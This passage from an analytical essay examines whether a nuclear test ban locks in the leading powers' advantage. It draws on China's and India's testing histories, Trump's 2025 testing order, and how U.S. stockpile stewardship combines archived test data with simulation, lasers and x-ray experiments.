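Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser to Trump, made a more ambitious case in Foreign Affairs in 2024. The Japan Times quotes him as writing that the United States must test new weapons for reliability and safety in the real world, which he thought would help it "maintain technical and numerical superiority" over the combined Russian and Chinese stockpiles. O'Brien expected testing to preserve an American lead, the opposite of what Eisenhower's advisers and McNamara believed. Even if he was right about technical superiority, numerical superiority depends mainly on how many weapons each side builds.

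### Trump's order and what followed

Trump addressed his "equal basis" order of 30 October 2025 to the Department of War, his administration's name for the Pentagon, and said the process would begin immediately. But the Energy Department tests warheads, as Lewis and Stein (2025) noted in their podcast episode *A Return to Nuclear Testing*. Some people therefore thought he meant tests of missiles and other delivery systems, while others feared a return to nuclear explosions.

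Three days later Wright said the order referred to "system tests" with "non-critical explosions", according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Says U.S. Will Resume Nuclear Testing* (2025). He explained that these tests check that the other parts of a weapon create the right geometry for a nuclear explosion, according to the American Institute of Physics. The department was already doing this work, so on Wright's reading the order changed little. Schneider thinks Wright was repeating material from his department's staff and had contradicted the president. In December the Congressional Research Service still found it unclear what policy change, if any, would follow.

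State Department officials later gave the order a broader meaning. *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing* (Schneider 2026) quotes Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary for arms control, as saying in February 2026 that Trump had been referring to Russian and Chinese tests that produced a nuclear yield. In remarks carried by Space War that month, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary, said that an equal basis meant a response to the standard that China and Russia had set, not multi-megaton explosions in the atmosphere. He also repeated Robinson's phrase from 1999, saying the United States would not remain at an "intolerable disadvantage".

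This reading would permit supercritical tests but leaves their size open. American officials put the explosion they attribute to China in 2020 at ten tons (Kimball, 2026, *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don't Make a Right*). They also say that China is preparing tests of hundreds of tons (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). If the United States matched those larger tests, its own would be close to the limit that the Pentagon favoured in 1995 and might be large enough to study boosting.

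The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for warheads, has told its laboratories and plants to "execute the president's directive" on testing by the end of 2028. Its deputy administrator, David Beck, gave the instruction in a memo of 11 February 2026, according to Salem (2026), in *NNSA memo requires mods to reach 100 pit capacity*. The agency has not said publicly what the directive requires. Four months before the memo, Beck told senators that there was no current technical need for nuclear tests, according to the Exchange Monitor's *Rosen grills NNSA defense programs nominee on nuclear weapons testing* (2025).

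The deadline of the end of 2028 would fit a real test. It falls 38 months after Trump's announcement, and under a 2022 directive the United States aims to be able to explode an existing warhead, with limited instruments, within 36 months of a decision. But subcritical experiments would also fit the memo's wording. The Exchange Monitor's *NNSA budget increase driven by weapons activities, no nuclear testing line item* (2026) reports that the agency's 2027 budget request has no separate line for nuclear testing. This is weak evidence against a planned test, because the agency has paid for test readiness through its other programmes since 2010.

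At the May hearing, Wright would not rule out an explosive test, saying the president might have reasons to test other than reliability. Brandon Williams, who heads the NNSA, called testing a "multidimensional problem" with technical, political and geopolitical parts. A test for political reasons might add very little to American test data. Steeves describes a "demonstration of resolve", in which the military would quickly explode an existing weapon with few or no instruments.

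No American nuclear test had been reported by early December 2026. On 30 September the National Nuclear Security Administration set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests elsewhere (NNSA, 2026). The administration was also seeking reciprocal visits to nuclear sites with China, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026). Visits that included test sites might help settle some of the accusations.

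Palmer Luckey, a founder of the weapons company Anduril, wanted the United States to resume nuclear testing to find out how well modern technology would withstand a nuclear attack (Bolt, *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing Nuclear Weapons Again*, 20 November 2026). These would be effects tests, so they would do little to improve warhead design.

### Miller's middle position

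Miller also believes that Russia and China secretly test at extremely low yields, but he opposes American testing for now. He treats whether the United States should respond politically as a separate question from whether its warheads need tests.

On the political question, Miller says the country should pursue what it needs for its own reasons. He cites Russian weapons that the United States was right not to copy, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile that he considers an expensive failure. The comparison is not entirely convincing, because Miller himself proposed low-yield tests in 1995 and can hardly regard them as another Russian mistake.

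Miller's technical argument is stronger. Scientists at the laboratories examine the stockpile every year and have concluded that it does not currently need nuclear tests. He accepts their judgement and would change his mind if they did. Until then, he would spend the money on modernising American nuclear forces, including a new sea-launched cruise missile.

Schneider and Miller therefore disagree more about how the United States should judge its own position than about what Russia and China are doing. Miller asks whether American weapons still work, and the old test data need only be good enough to answer that, whatever rivals learn. Schneider also worries that Russia and China will have more confidence in their weapons than the United States has in its own. Scheber's doubts about the archive are a problem for Miller too, because the annual judgement he relies on comes partly from computer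 models, and most of the old tests were not designed to check those models.

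## Why China and India saw the ban as protecting the leading powers

Chinese weapon scientists shared Washington's view that a test ban would favour whichever country had already learned the most, and in 1986 they used it as a reason to test faster. In 1996 Indian diplomats objected that a ban on explosions would leave laboratory work open to the states that already had test data. Governments that want to keep testing have reason to exaggerate how far behind they are, so China's and India's actions are better evidence than their statements.

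### The Chinese proposal of 1986

China stopped testing for 30 months after December 1984. Ray (2015) reconstructs this period from Chinese memoirs and press reports in *Red China's "Capitalist Bomb"*, a study for the U.S. National Defense University. China's leader, Deng Xiaoping, was cutting the armed forces and moving money to civilian projects. In July 1985 Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev declared a moratorium and challenged President Reagan to sign a test ban. China's weapons scientists feared that the United States would accept.

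A ban would have come at a bad time for China's weapons scientists. The December 1984 test had confirmed the principles behind a smaller thermonuclear warhead and a neutron bomb, which releases more of its energy as radiation and less as blast. But in 1986 Yu Min, who led the theoretical work, reported that after ten years of research on miniaturisation, the scientists still had to turn those principles into finished weapons.

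Deng Jiaxian, a former director of the weapons laboratory, was dying of cancer that year. He called Yu and a colleague, Hu Side, to his hospital bed, and together they wrote a report to the Communist Party's Central Committee. In Ray's summary, they warned that the other nuclear powers might soon need no more tests and that political pressure for a ban could then grow. They recommended faster testing so that China could finish a miniaturised warhead first. They used personal contacts to get the report directly to Deng Xiaoping, and the Central Committee approved and funded it. A profile of Yu from the Beijing Institute of Technology (2023) says that he and Deng Jiaxian had analysed world trends in nuclear weapons and judged what stage China had reached, and that events proved the proposal important.

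Chinese accounts often credit the scientists with the stronger claim that the superpowers were near the limit of what design could improve and would stop testing to hold others back. Ray's summary includes the idea that the leading powers would soon have finished, but does not attribute that motive to them. The lock-in argument does not depend on the motive, because a ban would have stopped China's work at the same point either way.

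Bethe's working group had likewise expected in 1958 that the United States would run out of improvements first. Eisenhower's advisers concluded that the leading country should seek a ban soon, while the Chinese scientists concluded that a country further behind should speed up its testing.

The report was also a funding request by an institution that was losing influence. Several of its patrons had retired from the leadership in September 1985, and a warning that time was running out was probably the scientists' best argument for money. They may still have been right, because if Reagan had accepted Gorbachev's offer and China had joined the ban, China would have had evidence that a small warhead could work but no tested design for one.

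### The final Chinese series

China resumed testing in June 1987 with a large underground explosion, presumably of a warhead for the DF-5, its only intercontinental missile at the time. It tested a neutron bomb in September 1988. Ray counts 11 more tests between 1990 and 1996, most of them probably to develop lighter warheads for two new missiles, the land-based DF-31 and the submarine-launched JL-2. At least one may have had another purpose, since *The Chinese nuclear tests, 1964–1996* (Reed, 2008) reports a joint test with Pakistan around 1990.

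The 13 tests after the proposal make up more than a quarter of China's total of 45, or 46 by another count. They averaged 1.3 a year over the ten years from 1987 to 1996, slower than the 1.6 a year of the twenty years to the end of 1984, when China conducted 32 tests. China hurried mainly at the end, with seven tests between the start of 1993 and July 1996, when a treaty was near.

These last tests may have greatly improved China's warheads. Zhang (2025), in *The Untold Story of China's Nuclear Weapon Development and Testing*, concludes from Chinese sources that China can make smaller and lighter warheads than some analysts had thought. Mark Schneider, who supports renewed American testing, gives some of the book's figures in *Covert Nuclear Testing and the Enormous Increase in Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capability* (2026). One warhead, tested in 1992 for the DF-31, weighed 210 kilograms and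 yielded 425 kilotons. Another, finished by 1996 for the later DF-41, weighed 95 kilograms and yielded 95 kilotons. According to Schneider, Zhang rates them as 80 and 90 per cent as efficient as two American submarine warheads, the W88 and the W76.

If these figures are correct, Gregory Kulacki was too pessimistic about China when he wrote that its designers had learned barely enough to put one warhead on each new missile. China would have gained a lot from a few tests, as expected under the lock-in argument for a country that is behind. But it would also have closed most of the gap in yield for a given weight by the time it stopped testing. That would weaken the argument, because the ban would have had less of a lead to preserve. The figures measure only efficiency, not how reliable the Chinese warheads are or how far their designers could safely change them.

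### What China asked for, and why it signed

In June 1993 a group of American arms control specialists met about 25 Chinese experts in Beijing, including Hu Side, by then deputy director of the weapons laboratory. The Natural Resources Defense Council's *The Comprehensive Test Ban* gives the American notes of the meeting. Hu asked that the discussion stay out of the newspapers but accepted that a report would go to arms control specialists and the American government. The Chinese were probably franker than they would have been in public, although they knew officials in Washington might read their remarks.

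They repeatedly compared roughly 1,000 American tests with China's 38, and pointed out that the United States wanted 15 more before it stopped. They thought the United States should stop first, regardless of what other countries did. One of them, Chen Xueyin, said that no country should use a ban to limit others while preserving its own superiority.

Chen also complained that a ban would freeze a situation in which the United States and Russia had ten times as many weapons as Britain, France or China. But a test ban doesn't limit how many copies of a tested warhead a country builds, so any advantage it locked in would have to be in warhead design. China has announced no test since 1996, yet its arsenal grew from about 200 warheads in 2019 to 600 in 2025, according to American government estimates cited in *The Bomb is Back* (Zhao, 2026).

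Another participant asked whether computer simulation could replace American tests and guarantee that the weapons worked. Christopher Paine, one of the Americans, replied that simulation and archived test data would be enough to maintain existing weapons, but that experts disagreed about how much simulation could help with new ones. China was poorly equipped to do the same. In 1990, according to Reed, its weapon researchers had only one supercomputer capable of two-dimensional calculations of how material flows in an imploding weapon. It was 1,300 kilometres from Beijing, and the designers had to travel there until a second machine began running in the capital in 1993.

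The Chinese wanted the treaty to ban even very small nuclear explosions because they believed a test below one kiloton could have great military significance. This position is consistent with a fear of American superiority, but it does not prove that Chinese scientists thought they would learn less from small tests than American scientists would, since the Pentagon's 500-ton limit would have let China test openly too. Chen also argued that without tests, every country would lose confidence in its warheads, which would help bring about disarmament.

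China also wanted the nuclear powers to promise, as a further condition, never to use nuclear weapons first, or not to use them at all. Its experts called this more important than testing. *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* traces similar proposals to China's statement after its first test in 1964. At the Beijing meeting, the experts said China might stop testing by September 1996 if the others made such a promise. China needed only a few more tests, for warheads with explosives less likely to go off in an accident, but the experts weren't sure it could finish them in time.

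*Toward a nuclear-weapon-free world* records that after a test in October 1993, the Chinese government told the United Nations Secretary-General that it would stop testing once a treaty was in effect. China conducted its last test on 29 July 1996, began a moratorium the next day and signed the treaty on 24 September. It gave up its condition of a no-first-use agreement, which its experts had called more important than testing, but it did not sign until it had finished its tests.

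Kulacki likewise thinks that China stopped testing last because its designers needed time to perfect a lighter warhead for a mobile missile. Political pressure probably mattered too. In *克林顿政府对中国核试验可能产生的影响* ("The Clinton Administration's Possible Effect on China's Nuclear Tests"), Shen (1993) expected American support for a halt to combine with pressure from states without nuclear weapons.

China also had a lead over India to protect. Paine told the 1993 meeting that a ban would help prevent the spread of two-stage weapons and could hold back India, which would presumably suit China. Chen agreed that countries need tests to develop advanced warheads, especially thermonuclear ones. By July 1996 China had conducted 45 tests and India one. A treaty that preserved America's advantage over China would also preserve China's advantage over India, although the notes don't show that this persuaded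 anyone in Beijing.

Some Chinese scientists still resented the treaty after their government signed it. In 2002 Kulacki heard a scientist who had played a key role in the testing programme give an impassioned talk to colleagues at a weapons institute in Beijing. The scientist denied that moral or environmental concerns lay behind the treaty and said the two superpowers had wanted to lock in their advantage over China. American supporters of the ban make almost exactly the same argument, though the speaker was looking back and had no direct knowledge of American motives.

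### India's refusal in 1996

India had called for an end to nuclear tests since 1954. In 1993 it joined the United States in sponsoring a United Nations resolution in favour of a comprehensive treaty. But in June 1996 its ambassador in Geneva, Arundhati Ghose, announced that India could not sign the negotiated text.

India's main technical objection was that the treaty would ban explosions but allow the nuclear powers to keep improving their weapons in laboratories. They could run computer simulations and subcritical experiments, and interpret the results using data from past tests. India had data from only one explosion, in 1974. It wanted the treaty to ban this laboratory work too, and to commit the nuclear powers to eliminating their weapons within a fixed period.

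India thus believed that old test data would remain useful under a ban, an important part of the lock-in argument. American supporters of the ban expected restraint to slow everyone's progress, but India expected the leading powers to keep advancing. If India was right, the gap in design knowledge could even grow during a moratorium.

Ghose also gave reasons that had little to do with data. She said that India's neighbours were continuing their weapons programmes, and that India could not accept limits on its own options while the nuclear powers kept their arsenals. India also objected to a rule that the treaty could not take effect without India's ratification, which it saw as an attempt to pressure a sovereign state.

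India had also come close to testing. In late 1995, American satellites detected preparations at India's Pokhran test site, and Washington pressed Prime Minister Narasimha Rao not to go ahead. His government objected that the treaty favoured experienced testers, and it had apparently considered gaining more experience itself before the treaty was ready.

### The tests of 1998 and the dispute over them

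Atal Bihari Vajpayee's new government tested five devices at Pokhran on 11 and 13 May 1998. Indian officials put the yield of the largest, a thermonuclear device, at about 45 kilotons. Another was a fission device of roughly 15 kilotons, and the remaining three yielded less than one kiloton each. After the second round, the government said the tests would provide data for better computer simulation and help India conduct subcritical experiments if it needed them. It then declared a moratorium. India still had not joined the treaty in 2025 (Horschig 2025, *Fragile Consensus*).

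India had failed to get the treaty to restrict laboratory work, but it had since acquired from its own tests some of the data that makes such work useful. The three smallest devices support the official explanation, since explosions below one kiloton are poor displays of power. But officials also had a motive to say that the tests had given India what it needed, because this let them announce a moratorium without admitting that the country might need more tests.

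Several seismologists outside India soon estimated that the explosions of 11 May had released far less energy than India claimed. P. K. Iyengar, a former head of India's Atomic Energy Commission, suggested that the thermonuclear device's second stage had burned only partly. In 2009 K. Santhanam, who had coordinated the defence research organisation's preparations for the tests, said publicly that the device had fallen well short of its intended yield. He argued that India needed more tests and should not sign the treaty. R. Chidambaram, who had led the atomic energy department in 1998, and Anil Kakodkar, its head in 2009, insisted that the device had worked as designed. They cited measurements of radioactive debris and argued that local geology had led the seismologists to underestimate the yield.

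Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, and India has no second thermonuclear test for comparison. If Santhanam is right, the moratorium leaves India with a serious doubt that another full test might resolve, and the gap in test data is a real handicap. If Chidambaram and Kakodkar are right, a handful of explosions was enough for the arsenal India wanted, and the hundreds of additional American tests produced little that India needed. Both sides had institutional reputations to defend, and Santhanam spoke when President Barack Obama's support for the treaty had revived talk of pressure on India to sign.

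### Other reasons to test

Both countries had reasons to test besides gathering data. In October 1994 a senior Chinese Foreign Ministry official told reporters that China needed a little more testing "just to show that we can do it", so that nobody would try to blackmail it (Los Angeles Times, 1994). He was referring to American nuclear threats during the Korean War. He also said that China was interested in an American proposal to replace tests with computer simulation, so bargaining over technology may have played a part too.

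Zhao emphasises limited resources, imitation of the superpowers, the beliefs of individual leaders and the weapons establishment's own interests. The state has honoured nuclear scientists as models of patriotism, and whole families have worked in the programme for generations. These influences could create demand for tests even if more data were not especially useful.

Prestige and practical motives are hard to separate in the case of China's neutron bomb. By 1988 relations with the Soviet Union had improved, and Liu Huaqiu, who had worked on the bomb's tests, argued in print that China did not need the weapon, though he thought it should master the technology and hold it in reserve. China tested the design that September, and Ray found no evidence that it ever deployed one. He partly attributes this to Chinese leaders' belief that they had to match whatever other advanced states could do,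 which is a matter of prestige. But a country that expects a test ban also has a practical reason to test a weapon it has no immediate plans to build, because it may not get another chance.

India openly gave regional rivalry as a motive for its 1998 tests. After the first tests, Vajpayee wrote to President Clinton about a nuclear-armed neighbour, meaning China, that had attacked India in 1962 and had helped Pakistan. His party had also long wanted India to declare itself a nuclear power. A government with these aims might have tested even if it thought the American archive was worthless.

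Prestige and regional rivalry explain the Chinese series less well. One or two explosions would have been enough to show that China could still build a bomb, but it conducted 11 in its last seven years of testing and accepted considerable diplomatic damage to finish them. The simplest explanation is that its leaders believed their scientists' warning that a ban would make the missing knowledge very hard to get.

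That belief is weaker evidence about how large the American lead was. Chinese and Indian scientists knew what their own programmes lacked, but they had to use test counts, publications and intelligence to infer what American designers knew. The 1986 report was therefore most reliable about China's own position. Chinese scientists knew that China had not yet tested the small warhead it wanted, but they could not be sure how close American designers were to the limits of improvement.

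## What a nuclear test measures and how simulation uses it

India expected old test data to make laboratory work more useful, and American weapon scientists agree, although they mostly talk about maintaining warheads. Their simulations combine rough measurements of complete nuclear explosions from the old tests with precise measurements of separate parts of the process from current laboratory experiments. Scientists need both kinds of measurement to know how far they can trust a simulation.

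### What the instruments recorded

*How Archival Test Data Contribute to Certification* (Mortensen, Scott and Colgate, 2003) describes the measurements that Los Alamos scientists most often compare with simulations.

| Measurement | What scientists detected | What they inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Ground shock | Movement of the surrounding rock | Total yield |
| Reaction history | Gamma rays over time | How fast the chain reaction grew |
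| Neutron output | Timing and energy of escaping neutrons | The energy spectrum, and the temperature of the fusing material |
| Pinhole image | Pattern of neutrons on a fluorescent plate | Where in the device the reactions took place |
| Debris chemistry | Isotopes in samples drilled from the cavity | The number of fissions and the exposure to neutrons |

American scientists recorded a reaction history in every test from the first, in July 1945. While a chain reaction grows at a steady rate, the number of neutrons after a time *t* is *N*₀*e*^(α*t*), where *N*₀ is the starting number and α (alpha) is the growth rate. To predict alpha, a simulation has to calculate the movement of the metal and the multiplication of the neutrons together. If the prediction is wrong, designers know that at least one of these calculations is wrong, but not which.

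Debris chemistry gave a second estimate of the yield, independent of ground motion. Crews drilled into the collapsed cavity, recovered some of the debris and measured the proportions of isotopes in it. If the two estimates disagreed, scientists knew they had misunderstood the device or one of the measurements.

The explosion would have destroyed any detector close to it before the radiation reached its peak. Engineers therefore put the main detectors at the top of a tall rack, with a line of sight to the device through long pipes. A loaded rack could weigh 300,000 pounds, and cables connected it to recording equipment in trailers on the surface. The pinhole camera usually sent up a single image before the shock destroyed it. In Gibson (2025), *Clouds and craters*, Mary Hockaday, a retired Los Alamos physicist who worked on these instruments, recalls months of preparation for a nanosecond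 of data.

### Why one test gave few answers

It is hard to get information out of an exploding nuclear weapon. George Miller, a former director of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory who was responsible for more than a dozen tests, calls the device "optically thick" in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* (Miller, 2025). Outside instruments could record overall results but rarely showed why the device had behaved as it did. According to Miller, scientists never measured even the yield directly. They inferred it from other quantities and used simulations and non-nuclear experiments to work out the details.

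Space and money also limited how many instruments a test could carry. Radiation scattered from one pipe could spoil the measurement in the next, so each needed its own shielding. Mortensen and colleagues say that American shafts ranged from 4 to 12 feet across, depending mainly on the number and complexity of the instruments. The narrowest were only a foot wider than the 3-foot shaft that American visitors saw at Semipalatinsk in 1988, which weakens the inference, drawn from that visit, that American tests always yielded more data than Soviet ones.

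Designers usually chose their measurements to find out whether a new device worked. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2006), a report by Congress's audit office, found that most tests measured broad indicators such as yield, and that only a few were meant to reduce uncertainty about a particular part of the nuclear explosive. This supports Thomas Scheber's complaint that the laboratories did not design most of their tests to check computer models.

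The United States also ran too few tests to calculate reliability from the proportion of successes. According to *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* (Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl, 2016), it built more than 70 types of warhead and conducted about 790 weapons-related tests. That is an average of about eleven tests per type at most, and designers often changed the device from one test to the next. Miller adds that, with very few exceptions, the laboratories never tested a stockpiled weapon under conditions close to those of military use. He says the weapons "were never certified by nuclear tests". Experts certified them by considering the tests together with calculations, laboratory experiments and the safety margins in the design.

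This seems to make nuclear tests less important than the lock-in argument assumes, but tests could also reveal that designers had left something out. Frankel and colleagues describe a history of surprises in American testing about the performance and safety of weapons, the vulnerability of military equipment and the environments that explosions created. Miller gives an example from his own career. In 1974 he joined a group working on part of the B77 bomb, whose design used new concepts that the available tools could not yet handle. The device did not perform as expected in its test, so the group produced a completely different design, which worked at nearly full yield about four months later.

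A laboratory experiment can also produce surprises, but only about the part of the process it reproduces. No permitted experiment shows how all the parts of a warhead behave together in a nuclear explosion. The claim that nuclear tests gave unique knowledge is most convincing for this combined behaviour.

### From physical laws to a prediction

A weapon simulation starts from general physical laws, such as the conservation of mass, momentum and energy, and from equations for how radiation and neutrons travel. Programmers divide the weapon into many small cells. The computer calculates how the material and energy in each cell change over a very short time, then repeats the calculation from the new conditions. Smaller cells and shorter steps usually give a more accurate answer but take more computing.

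A simulation requires data on how each material behaves, in addition to the physical laws. These data include the density of a metal at a given pressure and temperature, and how easily x-rays pass through it when it is hot. Scientists measure these properties in laboratories where they can. For more extreme conditions, they have to extrapolate or rely on theory.

Simulations still leave out some of the physics, either because nobody understands it well enough or because the computer is too slow to include it. Programmers use an adjustable parameter, a number that stands in for the missing process. According to GAO, in 2006 the United States still had no complete set of equations connecting a nuclear explosion to basic physical principles, after more than sixty years of designing weapons.

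Scientists calibrate a simulation by simulating a past nuclear test, comparing the results with the measurements and adjusting the parameters until the two agree. They then validate it by simulating other tests without further adjustment to see whether the predictions hold. If the simulation does well, they use it to estimate how aging or engineers' alterations affect a warhead's performance.

The comparison requires care, because the archive mostly holds films, chemical samples, written records and traces from oscilloscopes (instruments that draw an electrical signal as a curve). A National Academies committee (2009) that reviewed how Los Alamos and Livermore use these records found that the laboratories simulate the measuring equipment as well as the weapon. The weapon code predicts the radiation. Scientists then calculate the trace that the detector, cable and oscilloscope would have produced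 from it, which they can compare with the original. This method also requires younger scientists to learn what the instruments could and could not record.

Miller says that during the testing era designers had to calibrate their simulations extensively to individual tests, and often used different settings for closely related devices. Modern simulations can reproduce all the tests in a broad category of warheads, often without much recalibration. One such category is devices that use insensitive high explosive, which is less likely to go off in an accident. But no single approach can yet reproduce every American test.

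### How two errors can cancel

A simulation can match an old test for the wrong reasons. Suppose that two processes contribute 60 and 40 units to the yield of a device. A simulation that wrongly gives them 70 and 30 still matches the measured yield of 100. Now suppose that ageing halves the contribution of the first process. The real yield falls to 30 + 40 = 70, but the simulation predicts 35 + 30 = 65 because its two errors no longer cancel.

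Measurements of other quantities make this mistake easier to find, because a simulation with the wrong balance between the two processes might predict the yield correctly but get the neutron output wrong. Tests of related devices also help, since errors that cancel in one design often don't cancel in another. Older codes needed different settings within a single family of devices, a sign that they were compensating for missing physics. Modern simulations that match a whole category with one set of parameters are much less likely to be right by accident, though an error that affects every device in the category in the same way could still go undetected.

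Another difficulty with validating simulations against old tests is that everyone who improves a simulation today can look up the results first. Scientists can keep some tests out of the calibration, but they already know roughly what those tests showed. A prediction made before an experiment is a stricter check, but the United States can now make such predictions only for experiments that fall short of a nuclear test.

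Mortensen and colleagues acknowledge that simulations do not always reproduce all the data, and that designers then judge subjectively whether a calculation is still valid. Other designers review these judgments, a process that generally takes years. Miller thinks overconfidence is now the main risk at the laboratories, because the people who judge the stockpile have to understand what they don't know. He doubts that a few demonstration tests would help, since they would probably work and make everyone more confident.

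### Margins and uncertainties

Since 2001 Los Alamos and Livermore have tried to express these judgements in numbers. GAO describes the method, which the laboratories call quantification of margins and uncertainties. Experts list the steps that matter most for a weapon to work. For each one they estimate the margin *M* between its expected performance and the point of failure, and the uncertainty *U* in that estimate. They then calculate *M*/*U*, and a ratio well above 1 means the step should work even if the estimate is off by as much as the experts think possible.

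Suppose a step in a warhead has a margin of 30 units and an uncertainty of 15, so *M*/*U* is 2. Engineers then replace an old component with a slightly different one. The best estimate of the margin stays at 30, but scientists are less sure of it and raise the uncertainty to 25. The ratio falls to 1.2. There is now much less room for error, though nothing has necessarily gone wrong with the warhead. To get back to 2, the laboratories could reduce the uncertainty to 15 again with better experiments or a better-validated simulation, or redesign the warhead to raise the margin to 50.

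The second option, increasing margins, limits how much an advantage in test data matters. Miller says the laboratories have increased margins whenever they needed to, by methods that don't require more nuclear material. A country with fewer tests could also build larger margins into its warheads and accept more uncertainty. Its warheads would probably be heavier or have lower yields, but they would not have to be less reliable.

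Old test data mostly affect *U*. The National Academies committee concluded that when a simulation models some physics badly or omits it, scientists can assess the resulting error only by comparing the simulation with data. Running the code longer or on a faster computer will not reveal a process that the code leaves out.

The ratio looks more exact than it is. In the 2003 paper that introduced the method, the laboratories said the margin should "significantly" exceed the uncertainty but did not define the word. GAO found that Los Alamos and Livermore calculated and combined uncertainties in different ways. Livermore started from possible causes of failure, while Los Alamos divided the explosion into stages and set conditions for each. A government advisory council reported in 2004 that it had seen no method, even in principle, for combining the separate ratios into one probability that the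 weapon would work.

These criticisms date from the method's early years. In 2005 JASON reported that the margin was large compared with the uncertainty for most of the possible failures the laboratories had examined, and by 2009 the National Academies committee found both laboratories using the method routinely. The basic problem remains that *U* includes only the uncertainties experts have thought of.

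Those experts also work for the laboratories whose programme they are assessing. Frankel and colleagues see an inherent conflict of interest in this and recommend a permanent independent review body. Miller considers the annual assessments rigorous, with competing teams and outside advisers to the military checking the work. Even so, he supports a broad external review and says the last one took place in 1999.

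### Computers, lasers and x-rays

Stockpile stewardship began with a plan by a small group of leaders from the three weapons laboratories and the Energy Department. Reis and colleagues, one of whom chaired the group, say the group expected the programme to cost $4 billion to $5 billion a year, about as much as nuclear testing had. The planners wanted to base confidence in the weapons on validated simulation instead of explosions. In 1993 they estimated that they had ten years to make computers 10,000 times faster than the best then available, before most of the experts with testing experience retired.

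Their target was 100 teraflops, or 100 trillion calculations a second. In November 2025, Livermore's El Capitan supercomputer ranked first in the world at 1.809 exaflops, according to its manufacturer, HPE (2025). That is about 18,000 times the original target. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2024) gives the machine's theoretical peak as 2.79 exaflops and says scientists will use it to maintain old warheads and develop two new ones, the W87-1 and the W93.

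*Thuc Hoang and the Advanced Simulation and Computing Team*, the Service to America Medals citation for El Capitan's team, says that until recently most computers were too rudimentary to model everything needed for a full reliability assessment. The laboratories had nevertheless certified the warheads every year, and certification never depended on simulation alone. An award citation may exaggerate what a new machine adds, but earlier simulations did involve considerable simplification.

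Simulation has found at least one apparent problem that nuclear tests had not. In Hot Air's *How supercomputers saved America's nuclear weapons* (2011), which reprints part of a press report, Livermore's weapons chief Bruce Goodwin says calculations showed that a weapon would "fail catastrophically" at a certain point between storage and its target. The military changed how it handled the weapon. This illustrates how simulation can examine conditions that no nuclear test covered. However, the public evidence comes from the head of the programme that made the discovery, and no nuclear test confirmed that the weapon would have failed.

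The National Ignition Facility at Livermore uses 192 lasers to compress and heat a tiny capsule of hydrogen until it fuses. In December 2022 an experiment there produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser energy, the first time a laboratory had achieved ignition. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2025) says researchers use the facility's data to help validate three-dimensional weapon codes and investigate questions left over from underground tests. The lasers can now deliver 2.2 megajoules, and the facility was still achieving ignition in 2026, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026).

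The facility's history is also evidence of how well simulations predict something new. When scientists planned it in the 1990s, their best codes indicated that ignition was feasible at that scale. Miller recalls that a 1997 National Academies report called ignition likely, though the committee's members privately gave it even odds. By 2016 the facility had still not achieved ignition. Reis and colleagues explain that small flaws in the capsule and uneven heating distorted the implosion far more than anyone had expected. Even the 110-nanometre plastic membrane that held the capsule in place made a substantial difference.

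Miller fairly regards the eventual success as proof that the methods of stewardship work, since better simulations and instruments helped scientists find the flaws. But the scientists also needed many failed experiments. A warhead design that went well beyond past tests could have similar unexpected flaws, and under a test ban its designers could not correct them through repeated full-scale tests.

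X-ray machines show the early part of a weapon's operation, before any nuclear explosion. At Los Alamos, the Dual-Axis Radiographic Hydrodynamic Test facility takes images of full-scale implosions in which a substitute metal replaces the plutonium. Subcritical experiments in Nevada use real plutonium. Reis and colleagues say both kinds of experiment are far more precise than anything available during the testing era.

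Dylan Spaulding of the Union of Concerned Scientists goes further in *The Nuclear Testing Moratorium Passes a Milestone* (Spaulding, 2026), arguing that these tools have largely removed the need for full tests. He says the remaining questions concern small deviations from the intended yield, and that scientists can answer them better with detailed experiments on plutonium than with a single explosion. His organisation campaigns against testing, but Miller, who spent his career designing weapons and running a weapons laboratory, agrees with much of his argument.

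Each facility reproduces only part of a nuclear explosion. The x-ray machine images objects with the size and shape of the real weapon part but made of a different metal, subcritical experiments use too little plutonium for a nuclear explosion, and the laser produces fusion in a capsule far smaller than a weapon. Scientists need a simulation to connect these results. Only the old tests provide measurements of an explosion in which all these processes happened together.

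### New results from old tests

The archive has changed since testing stopped, although no new tests have been added. The National Academies committee found that reanalysis had uncovered errors in the recorded data, in their original interpretation and in the computer models, some of which explained long-standing disagreements between simulations and tests. Los Alamos and Livermore also used slightly different methods to infer yields from debris chemistry, because they differed in how they converted measured fission products into a number of fissions. They were still trying to resolve this in 2009.

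Such errors matter because a simulation calibrated to a wrong measurement will reproduce the mistake. The committee was concerned that the laboratories had no formal system for correcting the archive, so a later scientist might use a number that a colleague had already found to be faulty. Some records were missing or were in individual scientists' safes. Records of the older tests were less complete, but the committee thought those tests were more likely to include failures and anomalies, which are especially useful for finding where a design stops working.

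Films of atmospheric tests are a public example. Between 1945 and 1962 the United States made about 10,000 films of 210 atmospheric explosions, at around 2,400 frames a second, according to OSTI's *Weapon Physicist Declassifies Rescued Nuclear Test Films*. The films were decomposing in vaults around the country when Greg Spriggs, a Livermore physicist, began to collect and scan them. By March 2017 his team had found roughly 6,500 and scanned about 4,200, but had reanalysed only 400 to 500.

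Physicists originally used the films to estimate yields from the growth of the fireball. The scans show its edge more clearly, and Spriggs told a public radio reporter that some of the old results were off by "20, maybe 30, percent" (WBGO, 2017). According to Scientific American's *Blasts from the Past*, physicists had tested their simulations against the original analyses. Some had therefore checked their work against inaccurate numbers for decades.

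These films show fireballs from devices more than sixty years old, so they are more useful for predicting the effects of nuclear explosions than for judging today's warheads. But they also show that a measurement can be made more accurate long after the event. If the data from underground tests of modern warheads contain comparable errors, correcting them would improve the stockpile simulations more directly.

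Livermore's solution of the "energy balance" problem is probably the most important known case. In the 1960s the laboratory developed its first two-dimensional simulations of how radiation and material move together in a weapon. When scientists compared them with actual tests, energy seemed to be missing, an apparent violation of conservation of energy. Miller says the problem lasted for five decades. It became more serious in 1992, because designers could no longer check their corrections with new tests.

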